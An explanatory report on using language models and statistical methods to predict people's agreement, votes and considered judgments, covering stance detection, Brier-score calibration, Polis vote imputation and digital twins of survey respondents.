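# Models of people's agreement as proxies for individual judgment

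## Stance, agreement and considered judgment

An opinion model estimates whether a person or group would agree with a statement. It usually works from information those people have already supplied, such as earlier votes, survey answers or an interview transcript. Statisticians have long used estimates of this kind to fill gaps in questionnaires. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, now produce them for almost any statement. Some uses are modest, such as guessing how a participant in an online consultation would have voted on a statement they never saw. Other proposals go much further and have a model cast votes for citizens or choose the treatment of a patient who can no longer speak. In these proposals, the model acts as a proxy, meaning a person or system whose output counts in place of someone's own answer, vote or choice.

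Whether an estimate can stand in for a person's judgment depends on what it estimates, and people who write about these models often fail to distinguish four things. The first is the stance a text expresses. A post about a new tax, for example, may be for it, against it or neither. The second is the set of statements the text's author would endorse, most of which the author has never seen. The third is the vote, which a person casts at a particular moment, on a particular wording, with particular options, often including the option to pass. The fourth is the person's considered judgment, the view they hold after adequate information, time and reflection.

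Stance, agreement and considered judgment usually go together, so it is easy to mistake one for another. Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's short statements, builds in one such mistake. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that the platform assumes people support the statements they submit. They never get to vote on those statements themselves. The assumption is probably right most of the time, but people also submit a statement to see how others react, or because they think somebody ought to raise it. In those cases, Polis treats the text as a vote of agreement that its author never cast.

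### Stance detection

Stance detection means classifying the attitude that a given text expresses towards a target. It is a standard task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and it has a simple form. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = f(t, u), \qquad \hat{y} \in \{\text{favor}, \text{against}, \text{neutral}\}$$

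where $u$ is the author's text and $t$ is the target, which may be an entity ("face masks") or a claim ("masks should be compulsory on trains"). The neutral label covers several situations at once: the text takes no position, it is ambiguous, or it has nothing to do with the target. In a conversation the model also receives the earlier turns, since a reply such as "exactly" has no stance on its own.

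Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) give typical examples of stance labels in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*. A tweet saying that life is sacred on all levels gets the label "against" for the target "Legalization of Abortion". A tweet about the use of gender research in nursing gets "none" for "Feminist Movement". Both examples show that the label depends on the target as well as the text, so the same text can get a different label when the target changes.

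Stance is also different from tone. The sentence "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), sounds negative but supports the policy. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give two messages about the 2016 American election, one from a person sad that Hillary Clinton lost and one from a person happy that Donald Trump won. The two seem to take opposite stances towards Clinton, so the paper's labelling of both as favourable to her looks like a mistake, and a reminder that people also get this task wrong.

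The best-known dataset comes from a 2016 competition, SemEval Task 6, in which entrants classified the stance of tweets towards targets such as "Atheism", "Hillary Clinton" and "Climate Change is a Real Concern". The later P-Stance dataset has 21,574 labelled tweets about three politicians in the 2020 presidential race. Newer datasets test models on targets that were not in their training data. Li and colleagues used two of these, VAST (3,006 English test items) and ZS-CSD (2,584 items from Chinese conversations), to test four general-purpose language models and Jev, a commercial model specialized for picking one option from a list. They did not train any of the models for the task.

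Their measure was macro-F1, which scores each label for both missed cases and false alarms and averages the scores across labels, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common label. The five systems scored between 73.8% and 78.1% on VAST and over a much wider range, from 53.2% to 73.6%, on the Chinese conversations. GPT-5.6 scored highest on both. All five did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase; GPT-5.6 dropped from 78.0% to 70.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that negations and qualifying conditions in the claims cause the lower scores. This matters here because the statements people vote on are claims, quite often with conditions attached.

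A deeper limit would remain even with better models. Annotators chose the "correct" labels in these datasets by interpreting the text, without asking its author. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe what this misses using a distinction from social psychology between a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, and an attitude, which is a related but private evaluation.

Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, measured the gap between what 1,129 people tweeted about Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines and what the same people answered in a large American survey. The respondents had volunteered their Twitter handles. Five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets by hand. The two annotators on a tweet mostly agreed when at least one of them felt very confident. For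 61% of the tweets on lockdowns, neither annotator felt very confident, and agreement on those tweets fell to 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Leaving neutral survey answers aside, annotators' labels such as "pro-Trump" and "anti-vaccine" matched users' answers over 90% of the time. But about 30% of the users whose tweets looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given an anti-vaccine or anti-mask answer, and about 25% of those who looked anti-Trump had answered as Trump supporters. The annotators almost never recognized users whose survey answers were neutral.

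The 30% share of false "pro" labels would probably be lower among ordinary users, because the researchers tried to sample equal numbers of users from each survey stance, although only 14% of respondents were anti-vaccine. Some people had also changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, typically by getting vaccinated. But this cannot explain all of the mismatch, because for any given interval of time, two survey answers from one person agreed clearly more often than a survey answer and a tweet did. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a similar mismatch for emotions, where labels from outside readers, both human and machine, differed from the labels that writers gave their own texts.

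### A complaint about a bus lane

Suppose someone posts on a neighbourhood forum that the new bus lane has added fifteen minutes to their drive to work. The city is consulting on the statement "Keep the bus lane, provided the buses run on time." Would that person endorse it?

A stance detector given the target "the bus lane" will most likely return "against", because the post criticizes the lane. If the target is the full statement, it should arguably return "neutral", because the post doesn't mention punctuality. Neither label answers the question, since "against" applies to a different target and "neutral" reflects only what the post leaves out, which is no evidence that the author is undecided.

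Three drivers with different views of the bus lane could have written the same post. One wants the lane gone and would still want it gone if every bus ran on time. Another is angry because the lane is empty for half the morning; if the buses came, she would put up with the delay and might even leave her car at home. A third has always supported the lane and thinks the fifteen-minute delay is worth it, but wrote the post on a bad day. A reader, human or machine, who has only the post cannot tell which of them wrote it, however well that reader understands language.

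The reader can estimate a proportion. If 40 out of 100 people who post such complaints would endorse the statement, then 0.4 is the right number to give for this author, but it describes the group. To do better, a model needs information about the individual, such as how she voted on bus priority elsewhere, whether she ever takes the bus, and what exactly annoyed her. It also has to account for the condition "provided the buses run on time". Some people will reject the statement because they do not believe the buses ever will, which is a judgment about the bus company more than about the lane.

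In the sample of 2020 tweets that Joseph and colleagues labelled, 6.4% of those about lockdowns mentioned homeschooling, and most of these came from exhausted parents. Many of the same parents supported lockdowns as a public health measure and were complaining about a burden they were willing to bear.

Posts can still be evidence of views they never mention. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two language models could reliably identify the political alignment of Debate.org and Reddit users, even from discussions that were not explicitly political. But political alignment is only a rough guide to someone's view on a specific question. Knowing that our driver leans left or right may move the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 or 0.3, which still leaves us unsure how she feels about a punctual bus.

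### Predicting what a person would endorse

The bus-lane question calls for endorsement prediction, which means estimating the probability that a given person would agree with a statement they have not yet answered. The estimate is based on the statement and whatever is known about the person. Its main advantage over stance detection is that the person's own answer, once given, can prove the estimate wrong.

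Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested a simpler version of the task, in which models predicted "agree" or "disagree" instead of probabilities. They used the positions of 5,775 users of Debate.org, a site where people recorded which side of a debate they supported. They ordered each user's positions by time, with the oldest 80% as background and the newest 20% as the test. They removed any background position that closely resembled a test item, so that a model could not copy the answer. Nine small open-weight language models then made the predictions with different amounts of information.

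With no information about the user, the models averaged a macro-F1 of 50.5%, about the same as guessing. Demographic details raised this to 56.0%, the user's earlier positions to 56.5%, and both together to 57.8%. The best model reached 63.5%. Religion was the easiest subject to predict. In some categories, such as music and humour, adding demographic details made the predictions worse.

The 57.8% and the 78% for stance detection come from different labels, people and models, so the gap between them doesn't show how much harder endorsement is to predict. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters are also far from the strongest available. Still, the modest gain from knowing a person's earlier positions (sixteen on average) fits what the bus-lane example suggests, which is that people's opinions are only loosely related and a few of them leave many others uncertain.

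Some models predict a degree of agreement instead of a probability. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, includes a prompt that gives a language model an interview transcript and a policy recommendation and asks for the person's "predicted agreement" from 0 (total disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). It asks separately how confident the model is. A score of 70 means lukewarm support, whereas a probability of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the person agrees at all, so an average score of 70 across a group doesn't mean that 70% of its members support the recommendation. The prompt also asks for a score of zero when the recommendation has nothing to do with the transcript. If that refers to the agreement score rather than the confidence score, the output records a person who said nothing relevant as totally disagreeing.

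### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Probability estimates should be judged on calibration and resolution as well as on how often they are right. The base rate is the share of all respondents who agree with a statement. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it puts at 80% turn out true. Resolution is how well the model's probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that don't. Weather forecasters worked out most of these ideas decades ago, because a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

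The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened. For $n$ people, with $f_i$ the forecast for person $i$ and $y_i$ equal to 1 if that person agrees and 0 if not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three parts. The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. Sort the people into groups that received the same forecast. Group $g$ holds a share $s_g$ of all the people, its forecast is $f_g$, and the share of its members who really agree is $a_g$. Those who agree each contribute $(1-f_g)^2$ and the others each contribute $f_g^2$. Multiplying out and rearranging, the average within the group is

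$$a_g(1-f_g)^2 + (1-a_g)f_g^2 = (f_g-a_g)^2 + a_g(1-a_g).$$

The first piece is the squared gap between what the model forecast for the group and what happened in it. The second is the disagreement that remains inside the group. Averaged over all groups, that remaining disagreement equals the disagreement in the whole population, $b(1-b)$ with $b$ the base rate, minus whatever the grouping has managed to sort out. Hence

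$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty},$$

where reliability is $\sum_g s_g(f_g-a_g)^2$, resolution is $\sum_g s_g(a_g-b)^2$ and uncertainty is $b(1-b)$.

The name "reliability" is misleading because the term measures calibration error, so zero is perfect. Resolution is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score, and *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) notes that resolution is perfect when it equals the uncertainty term. The uncertainty term depends only on the population, so no model can change it. It is also the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate, which makes it a natural benchmark; by the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

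### Eighty people out of a hundred

Suppose 80 of 100 people agree with a statement, and a model gives every one of them a probability of 0.8.

The model gives each of 100 people an 80% chance of agreeing, and 80 of them agree, so it is perfectly calibrated and its forecasts add up to the correct total. If we count every forecast above 50% as "agrees", the model is 80% accurate, but it is wrong about all 20 dissenters. Its forecasts don't help identify the dissenters, and anyone who knew the base rate could have made them without a model. In the decomposition of the Brier score, reliability and resolution are both 0, so the whole score of 0.16 is uncertainty.

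Three other models, applied to the same hundred people, are useful comparisons. The first separates people fairly well. It gives 0.95 to 80 people, of whom 76 agree, and 0.2 to the other 20, of whom 4 agree. The second gives 1 to 80 people chosen at random and 0 to the other 20. In a typical draw, 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 agree. The third gives 0 to everyone who agrees and 1 to everyone who doesn't.

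| Model | Predicted total | Individuals right | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for everyone | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 or 0.2 | 80 | 92 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Names from a hat | 80 | 68 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Everyone reversed | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |

Three of the four models get the total exactly right while getting between 8 and 32 individuals wrong, so a correct total is weak evidence that a model contains any information about the individuals being counted. The reversed model illustrates a property of resolution that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between forecasts but ignores the direction, so a model that is wrong about everybody has the maximum resolution. Resolution therefore has to be read together with reliability.

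Macro-F1 is low for the constant model, which always predicts agreement. The model's F1 score is 89% for people who agree and zero for people who disagree, which averages to 44%. Its accuracy is still 80%, so it helps to check which of the two measures a paper reports.

The constant model is adequate for a newspaper that only wants to know whether the bus lane is popular, provided the base rate came from a trustworthy source. It becomes inadequate as soon as anyone acts on the individual forecasts or cares which people disagree. Suppose 20 of the 100 people live along the road with the bus lane and only 5 of them want to keep it, compared with 75 of the 80 who live elsewhere. The forecast of 0.8 is still perfectly calibrated over the hundred, but it is 55 percentage points too high for the people on the road. A claim of good calibration always needs to include the group it applies to, and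 the group for which it fails may well be the one with the most at stake.

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, which also complicates what counts as a correct prediction. Some researchers therefore use normalized accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency.

### Considered judgment

So far, this report has treated a person's answer as ground truth. But a person can answer in four seconds about a proposal they have never heard of, and a model that predicts that answer perfectly has predicted only a quick reaction. Philosophers and political theorists have long wanted something better, usually called considered judgment.

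The philosopher John Rawls made the term central to moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He needed a starting point for his method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person goes back and forth between particular moral judgments and general principles, revising either, until they fit. Not every passing reaction should count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarizes it, the person should have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach the right decision. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, spell this out as a list of conditions. The person

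- wants to arrive at a correct judgment in the first place,
- is calm and clear-headed,
- does not stand to gain or lose by the answer,
- and holds the judgment with some confidence, or keeps to it over time.

Rawls changed these requirements over time. In the early 1950s he also required a "competent moral judge", meaning any adult of intellectual integrity with some basic education, but he later stopped mentioning that requirement.

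The conditions exclude only obvious sources of error. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have objected that a calm, confident and impartial person could in principle judge that everyone must occasionally kill at random, and this judgment would meet the conditions. Other critics find the conditions too strict. Joseph Raz argued that a lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to discard it before reflection begins. Rechnitzer and Schmidt agree that the conditions are too strict and would drop them altogether. For them, a considered judgment is one that has come through the process of reflection, whether or not it met the conditions beforehand.

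Deliberative theory, the branch of political theory that studies how citizens reason together about public questions, uses the term "considered judgment" a little differently. It emphasizes whether people have received balanced information, heard the best arguments from people who disagree, and had time to weigh them before they answer. Rawls's condition about gaining and losing does not suit this approach. Our driver loses fifteen minutes a day, so on a strict reading she could never form a considered judgment about the bus lane, and neither could bus riders. Deliberative theorists let people bring their interests to the discussion and rely on the exchange with others to keep those interests in check. Both traditions share the core definition of a considered judgment as a view held after adequate information, time and reflection.

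A person's considered judgment is much harder for a model to predict than their answer to a survey. Most datasets contain no considered judgments, so a model can score very well on them without being tested on this. Survey answers and considered judgments can differ, since discussion with balanced information does change people's opinions. The driver might learn that roadworks caused ten of her fifteen minutes of delay, or that the buses will never be punctual because the depot lacks drivers, and these would push her in opposite directions. Predicting her opinion afterwards requires predicting both what she would learn and how she would respond to it.

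In reflective equilibrium, the judgments are views that the person actually holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a principle, however elegant, has no influence on the outcome unless the person comes to accept it. On that account, even if a model correctly predicts that she would accept a principle, she has not yet made the judgment. Some practices have to rely on a prediction instead. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a relative choosing for an incapacitated patient asks what the patient would have chosen, because the patient cannot be asked.

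### When a decision binds

A decision is binding if it takes effect on people without further human approval. This doesn't depend on how good the decision is or how many people agree with it, so even a unanimous meeting may have no power to bind anyone.

Decision conferences, for example, are structured meetings, in use since 1979, in which people who know a problem from different sides work with an impartial facilitator to agree on a way forward. Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Common Ground*, simulated such meetings with language models and used stance detection to determine when the simulated participants had reached agreement. In the public sector, they write, the conference makes recommendations to the people who decide, who are often elected representatives. So even if a detector could perfectly identify agreement among real participants, the decision would still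 belong to the people receiving the recommendations.

A decision is binding, then, when a rule attaches consequences to an output. Imagine that a model predicts 80% support for keeping the bus lane. If the figure goes into a briefing and the council votes, the figure is advice. If the traffic regulations provide that the lane stays whenever predicted support exceeds one half, the same figure is a binding decision, and the 20% who disagree must live with the result although nobody asked them or anyone else. Now suppose the prediction takes effect after thirty days unless a councillor objects. This arrangement falls between the other two, and people easily mistake it for advice, but it is also binding under the definition because the lane can stay without anyone's approval.

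## Predicting votes on the Polis platform

The Computational Democracy Project, a non-profit, maintains Polis, which dates from 2012. Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted it nationally. A conversation opens with a question and a few short statements, called comments, from the organizers. Participants see one comment at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write comments for others to vote on, but about 90% only vote, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023).

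Polis puts the votes into a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. With 900 comments, each participant has a position in 900 dimensions, which is impossible to picture, so Polis reduces the matrix to two dimensions by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. If people who want a higher minimum wage also tend to want more public housing, a single direction can represent both. The two directions form the axes of a flat map on which each participant is a point.

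K-means clustering then sorts the points into opinion groups. It places a few centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis reports which comments divide the groups and which have support in all of them. Most organizers want the second kind, called "group-informed consensus", which depends on each group's tally as well as the overall total.

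### An almost empty matrix

A large conversation can have thousands of comments, while most participants vote on fewer than 100. Small and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the matrix may be empty. Counts for seven Polis conversations in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the share varies considerably. It is 96% in a conversation with 6,289 participants and 2,160 comments, and 69% in a small one with 126 participants. As *It Takes Three to Converse* notes, the gaps come from the design, because participants can keep adding comments that earlier participants never saw.

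Votes are also not missing at random. People who join early miss later comments unless they come back, and some opinion groups vote more than others. The routing algorithm, which picks the next comment to show, is more likely to pick comments that are new, that attract agreement or few passes, or that help to place people on the map. At any moment, it uses the same probabilities for everyone. Otherwise, some comments would go mostly to one group, which would make the overall totals hard to interpret.

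Principal component analysis needs a full matrix, so Polis already fills in missing votes before it draws the map. According to Lequeu and colleagues, it uses the comment's average vote for each empty cell, which assumes that people who haven't voted on a comment hold the average view of those who have. A model that also used a person's other votes should predict the missing ones better, and Small and colleagues hoped it would improve the map, the tallies and the routing.

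### The 2023 experiment

Small and colleagues were from the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic, whose language models they tested. They worked mainly with a 2018 conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where the local newspaper helped ask residents what changes would make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. About 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part.

The vote predictions came from a model with 170 billion parameters, trained only to continue text, without the fine-tuning or human feedback used to make a chatbot. The prompt introduced one user's voting history in a digital town hall, listed up to 30 of that user's most recent comments and votes, and ended with a new comment whose vote was left blank. The forecast was the probability the model gave to "Agree" or "Disagree" as the next word. In the paper's example, the participant has disagreed with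 one comment about school budgets and another about university tuition. The new comment, which has little to do with either, is a proposal to restrict officials from blocking constituents on social media.

Small and colleagues reported the result as a calibration plot of the predicted probability of agreement against the share of participants who did agree. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and this one came close. In most cases the model was at least 90% confident, and it was well calibrated at that level too. They found this surprising and took it as a sign that language models are already very capable of understanding human opinions.

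The published description fits models with different overall accuracy, so shortening it to "90% accuracy" misreads it. Suppose a calibrated model makes just over half of its forecasts with 90% confidence. If the rest are coin tosses, the model is right about 70% of the time. If the rest carry 85% confidence, it is right nearly 88% of the time. Small and colleagues give no accuracy figure that would distinguish between these cases.

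Small and colleagues' appendix on prediction gives the model's size, the limit of 30 votes and the sample prompt, but not the number of participants or votes in the test. It has no baseline, and it does not address whether the model was trained on the Bowling Green data, which is public. Small and colleagues describe the article as more qualitative than quantitative, and it is fair to treat the experiment as a pilot.

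The most important omission is a baseline that ignores a person's earlier votes, such as the average vote on each comment. Comparing the model with this baseline would test whether it had learned something from those votes. Some comments in a town hall are popular with nearly everyone, and a model can often predict which from the wording alone. Forecasts for such comments can be confident and calibrated without distinguishing between participants, like the constant forecast of 0.8 in the earlier example. The prompt also left out "pass", so the forecasts apply only to people who take a side. Someone who would have passed because they know nothing about the subject still gets a predicted opinion.

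### What a pooled plot can hide

The calibration plot pools forecasts across participants and comments. If the model makes ten forecasts for each of 100 participants, all at 90% confidence, good calibration means that about 100 of the 1,000 forecasts are wrong. The plot looks the same whether the model is wrong once about every participant or wrong all ten times about ten of them. Those ten would most likely be people with unusual combinations of views, since the model predicts one opinion from others that usually go with it.

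The same thing can happen to a group. Imagine a conversation with two opinion groups, one of 900 participants and one of 100. Somebody adds the comment "The city should run an early bus to the industrial park." Members of the smaller group vote against almost every kind of public spending, but many of them work early shifts there.

So far 90 people from the larger group have voted on the comment and 81 agree. Ten from the smaller group have voted and seven agree. If these voters are typical, 90% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support the bus. The model predicts each missing vote from people's votes on other comments. It gives the 810 members of the larger group who haven't voted a 0.9 probability of agreeing, which would be right, and the 90 in the smaller group a probability of 0.1, which would be far too low.

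| How the gaps are filled | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real views | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Model's probabilities | 90% | 16% | 83% |
| Probabilities rounded to votes | 99% | 7% | 90% |
| Comment's average vote | 88% | 86% | 88% |

The bus comment has majority support in both groups, so it is a point of consensus. Adding the model's forecasts makes it appear to divide them, though overall support changes by only five points. Rounding the forecasts to whole votes brings overall support within two points of the true figure but nearly eliminates support in the smaller group. Filling in the average vote doesn't distort the total either, but it moves the smaller group's estimated support towards the larger group's. The error is modest here, but if only two of the ten had agreed, the same method would have put the smaller group's support at 77%.

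These errors may not show up in the plot. Suppose the model made 9,000 other forecasts of 0.1 in the same conversation, and 900 of those people agreed, as predicted. Adding the 90 people with wrong forecasts, 63 of whom agree, raises the observed share from 10% to 10.6%.

There is some evidence that real errors cluster in this way, though it comes from politicians rather than Polis participants. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) compared several ways of predicting how members vote. All of them did best on the centre-left and progressive groups and worst on groups at the political edges. One simple method, which used the sentiment of a speech by each group's spokesperson, had an F1 score of 0.76 overall, 0.90 for the Socialists and Democrats, and 0.45 for the far-right Identity and Democracy group.

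### Simpler methods and Remesh

Statisticians had ways to fill in missing votes long before language models. Collaborative filtering, familiar from film recommendations, finds participants whose votes resemble yours and predicts that you will vote as they did. A latent factor model instead learns a few numbers for each person and each comment. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a version that predicts the vote of person $p$ on comment $c$ from five parameters, which in the usual form combine as

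$$\hat{v}_{pc} = m + a_p + b_c + f_p f_c.$$

Here $m$ is the average vote, $a_p$ is the person's general readiness to agree and $b_c$ is the comment's general popularity. The product $f_p f_c$ is positive when the person and the comment lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce the observed votes, then uses those values to estimate the unobserved votes. It does not use the comments' text, so it has no information about a comment nobody has voted on yet.

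Remesh, a commercial platform that the UN has used in peace-building, addressed this by adding a language model. Its participants also write answers and vote on each other's. In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) use the term "elicitation inference" for asking each person a few questions and inferring their answers to the rest. Their model, STUMP, represents each statement by numbers that a language model derives from its text, and learns each person's position from their votes. They report that the number of questions needed per person does not depend on the number of statements or participants.

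A large consultation would be much cheaper if that held up. In a later paper, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) imagine a "will matrix" with a row for every human being, to guide governments and AI systems. They define a person's will as their final deliberate judgments about possible futures, which is much closer to considered judgment than to a quick vote, and further still from an inferred vote.

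Lequeu and colleagues tested how well vote-prediction methods preserve the results of a consultation. They used seven conversations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, another civic platform, and hid 15% of the votes for the test. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on agree and disagree votes. A graph neural network, which treats votes as links between people and statements, scored highest. Collaborative filtering also did well, although it needs no training.

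But a method's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it distorted the results. Lequeu and colleagues checked whether each statement's approval rate, once a method had filled in the missing votes, stayed within the 95% confidence interval around the rate among people who had actually voted. No method achieved this for 95% of the statements in any of the 14 consultations. Differences in balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation on this measure. The graph network came fifth on it, collaborative filtering did poorly on most of the distortion and fairness measures, and STUMP offered the best compromise.

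The bus example suggests one reason why accurate predictions can still distort the results. The models in this benchmark predicted whole votes, and rounding turns a likely majority into near unanimity. The example also shows that the approval check can miss an error in a smaller group. For the 100 people who have voted on the bus, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 93%, so the filled total of 83% passes. For the ten voters in the smaller group, it runs from 40% to 89%, so the filled total of 16% fails by a wide margin.

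Lequeu and colleagues measure error for groups separately, by taking the largest error in any group's approval rate on each statement and averaging these errors across statements. Even the best method averaged 21.7 percentage points. This may be partly because there were few hidden votes. In the two Remesh consultations with demographic data, they average about one per statement, so a single wrong prediction can shift a group's rate from 0% to 100%. The approval check has a different weakness. It treats the people who voted as a random sample, so a model that correctly adjusted for who had voted could fail it.

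The benchmark tested one language model, Qwen3-8B, but only on three consultations from Remesh and Make.org, because the largest consultation would have required 250 million predictions. Like the 2023 experiment, it therefore doesn't compare a language model with simple methods on Polis votes. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models with a simple rule for predicting votes in the European Parliament, that each member votes with the majority of their group on that particular vote. The models did worse. The rule is hard to beat because it uses the group's actual votes, and members sided with their group about 95% of the time. A similar rule could be used on Polis, where some members of each group have usually voted on a comment already. It would probably be less accurate there, because Polis groups are likely to vote together much less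 consistently than parliamentary ones.

A person's votes predict their preferences better than their writing does. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) used a participant's own text to predict which of two statements that person had rated higher. On the Bowling Green data, a standard text model was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model relied heavily on wording, so it treated "it should be legal" and "it should be illegal" as similar. Training on artificial examples with similar wording and opposite stances raised its accuracy to 65.1%. Across 11 datasets, the same training gave an average accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 77.6% for a simple model fitted to participants' votes on the topic in question.

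### Amplify, never replace

Small and colleagues expected some of these problems. They warned that predictions could systematically misrepresent participants whose views don't follow the stereotypical ideological pattern, and they suggested several safeguards:

- publish the raw and the inferred tallies side by side,
- show inferred tallies only for comments where the model is confident,
- include only those participants about whom it is confident,
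- or attach margins of error.

In the bus example, filtering by confidence would not help, because the model's confidence is 90% for the people it gets wrong. A margin of error calculated from the model's own probabilities would be about six points either way, so the smaller group's 16% would look quite reliable. Publishing both tallies works if they are given for each group. Any reader would notice a problem on seeing "Seven of ten voters agree" next to "16% inferred support", but not on seeing 88% next to 83% for the whole conversation.

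In a separate experiment, Small and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to vote on the Bowling Green comments itself, then compared its probabilities for agree, disagree and pass with those of the two opinion groups. Its votes were distinct from both groups' but significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive group (p = 0.0002). It also passed less often than that group, despite having no experience of living in Bowling Green. This doesn't show that the vote predictions leaned the same way, because they came from a different model and Claude was giving its own answers. But that possibility is worth checking, especially for participants with only a few votes, because a model has little other information about them.

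Small and colleagues hold as a general rule that vote prediction should "be used only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them". They reject simulated participants on grounds of both performance and ethics. Better models may weaken the objection about performance, but the ethical objection doesn't depend on accuracy. People who take part in a deliberation also come to understand one another, gain confidence as citizens and sometimes emerge as leaders, and a perfect forecast of their votes provides none of this. Small and colleagues also fear that people would lose faith in the process. They allow simulated conversations for testing software and training facilitators, as long as nobody takes the results for public opinion.

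The rule is clear for a conversation among only simulated people. It is less clear for a partly filled matrix, where the participants are real but a model predicts most of their votes. In the smaller group, the model would supply 90 of the 100 votes on the bus, reversing the result among the ten people who actually voted. That looks more like replacement, even though everyone counted took part.

Using predictions to decide which comment a person sees next is easier to defend, because the person then casts a real vote. Small and colleagues propose showing people the comments on which their votes are hardest to predict. That would not help here, because the model predicts the smaller group's votes with high certainty and the bus comment would be shown to other people instead. Choosing comments by how many real votes each group has cast on them would avoid the problem. If another 30 members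 of the smaller group voted and 21 of them agreed, the 95% interval for the group's support would run from about 55% to 82%, enough to establish a majority for the bus without any predicted votes.

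## Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a language model that is given data about one real person, such as a long interview or hundreds of survey answers, and instructed to answer new questions as that person would. This is far more data than the model in the 2023 Polis experiment had, which was at most 30 earlier votes from each participant. If votes are hard to predict mainly because a few dozen earlier votes reveal little about a person, twins should do much better. Teams at Stanford and Columbia have each tested this on more than a thousand people, and their results seem hard to reconcile at first.

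### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another study, the American Voices Project. The script began with the participant's life story, then covered family, work, health, money, religion, policing and politics, and a language model generated follow-up questions. Participants said about 6,500 words on average.

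To make a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and told it to imitate the person. They then gave each twin the same tests as its human counterpart: 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances; a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits; and five economic games with real money, such as one in which players decide how much of $5 to share with a stranger. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), project leader Joon Sung Park compared a twin to a good friend, or perhaps a therapist, who can predict how somebody would answer.

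Two weeks later, the participants retook all the tests. They repeated 81.25% of their GSS answers (their test-retest consistency).

### Normalized accuracy

Park and colleagues mainly measured normalized accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. The twins matched 68.85% of the GSS answers, and dividing this by the participants' consistency of 81.25% gives 0.85. Random guessing would have matched 27%. A more demanding comparison is with twins that received only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology, which reached 0.71. For personality, the researchers used correlations instead of exact matches, and the normalized scores were 0.80 with the interview and 0.55 with demographics alone. In the economic games, the interview twins scored 0.66 but did not predict participants' choices significantly better than the demographic twins did.

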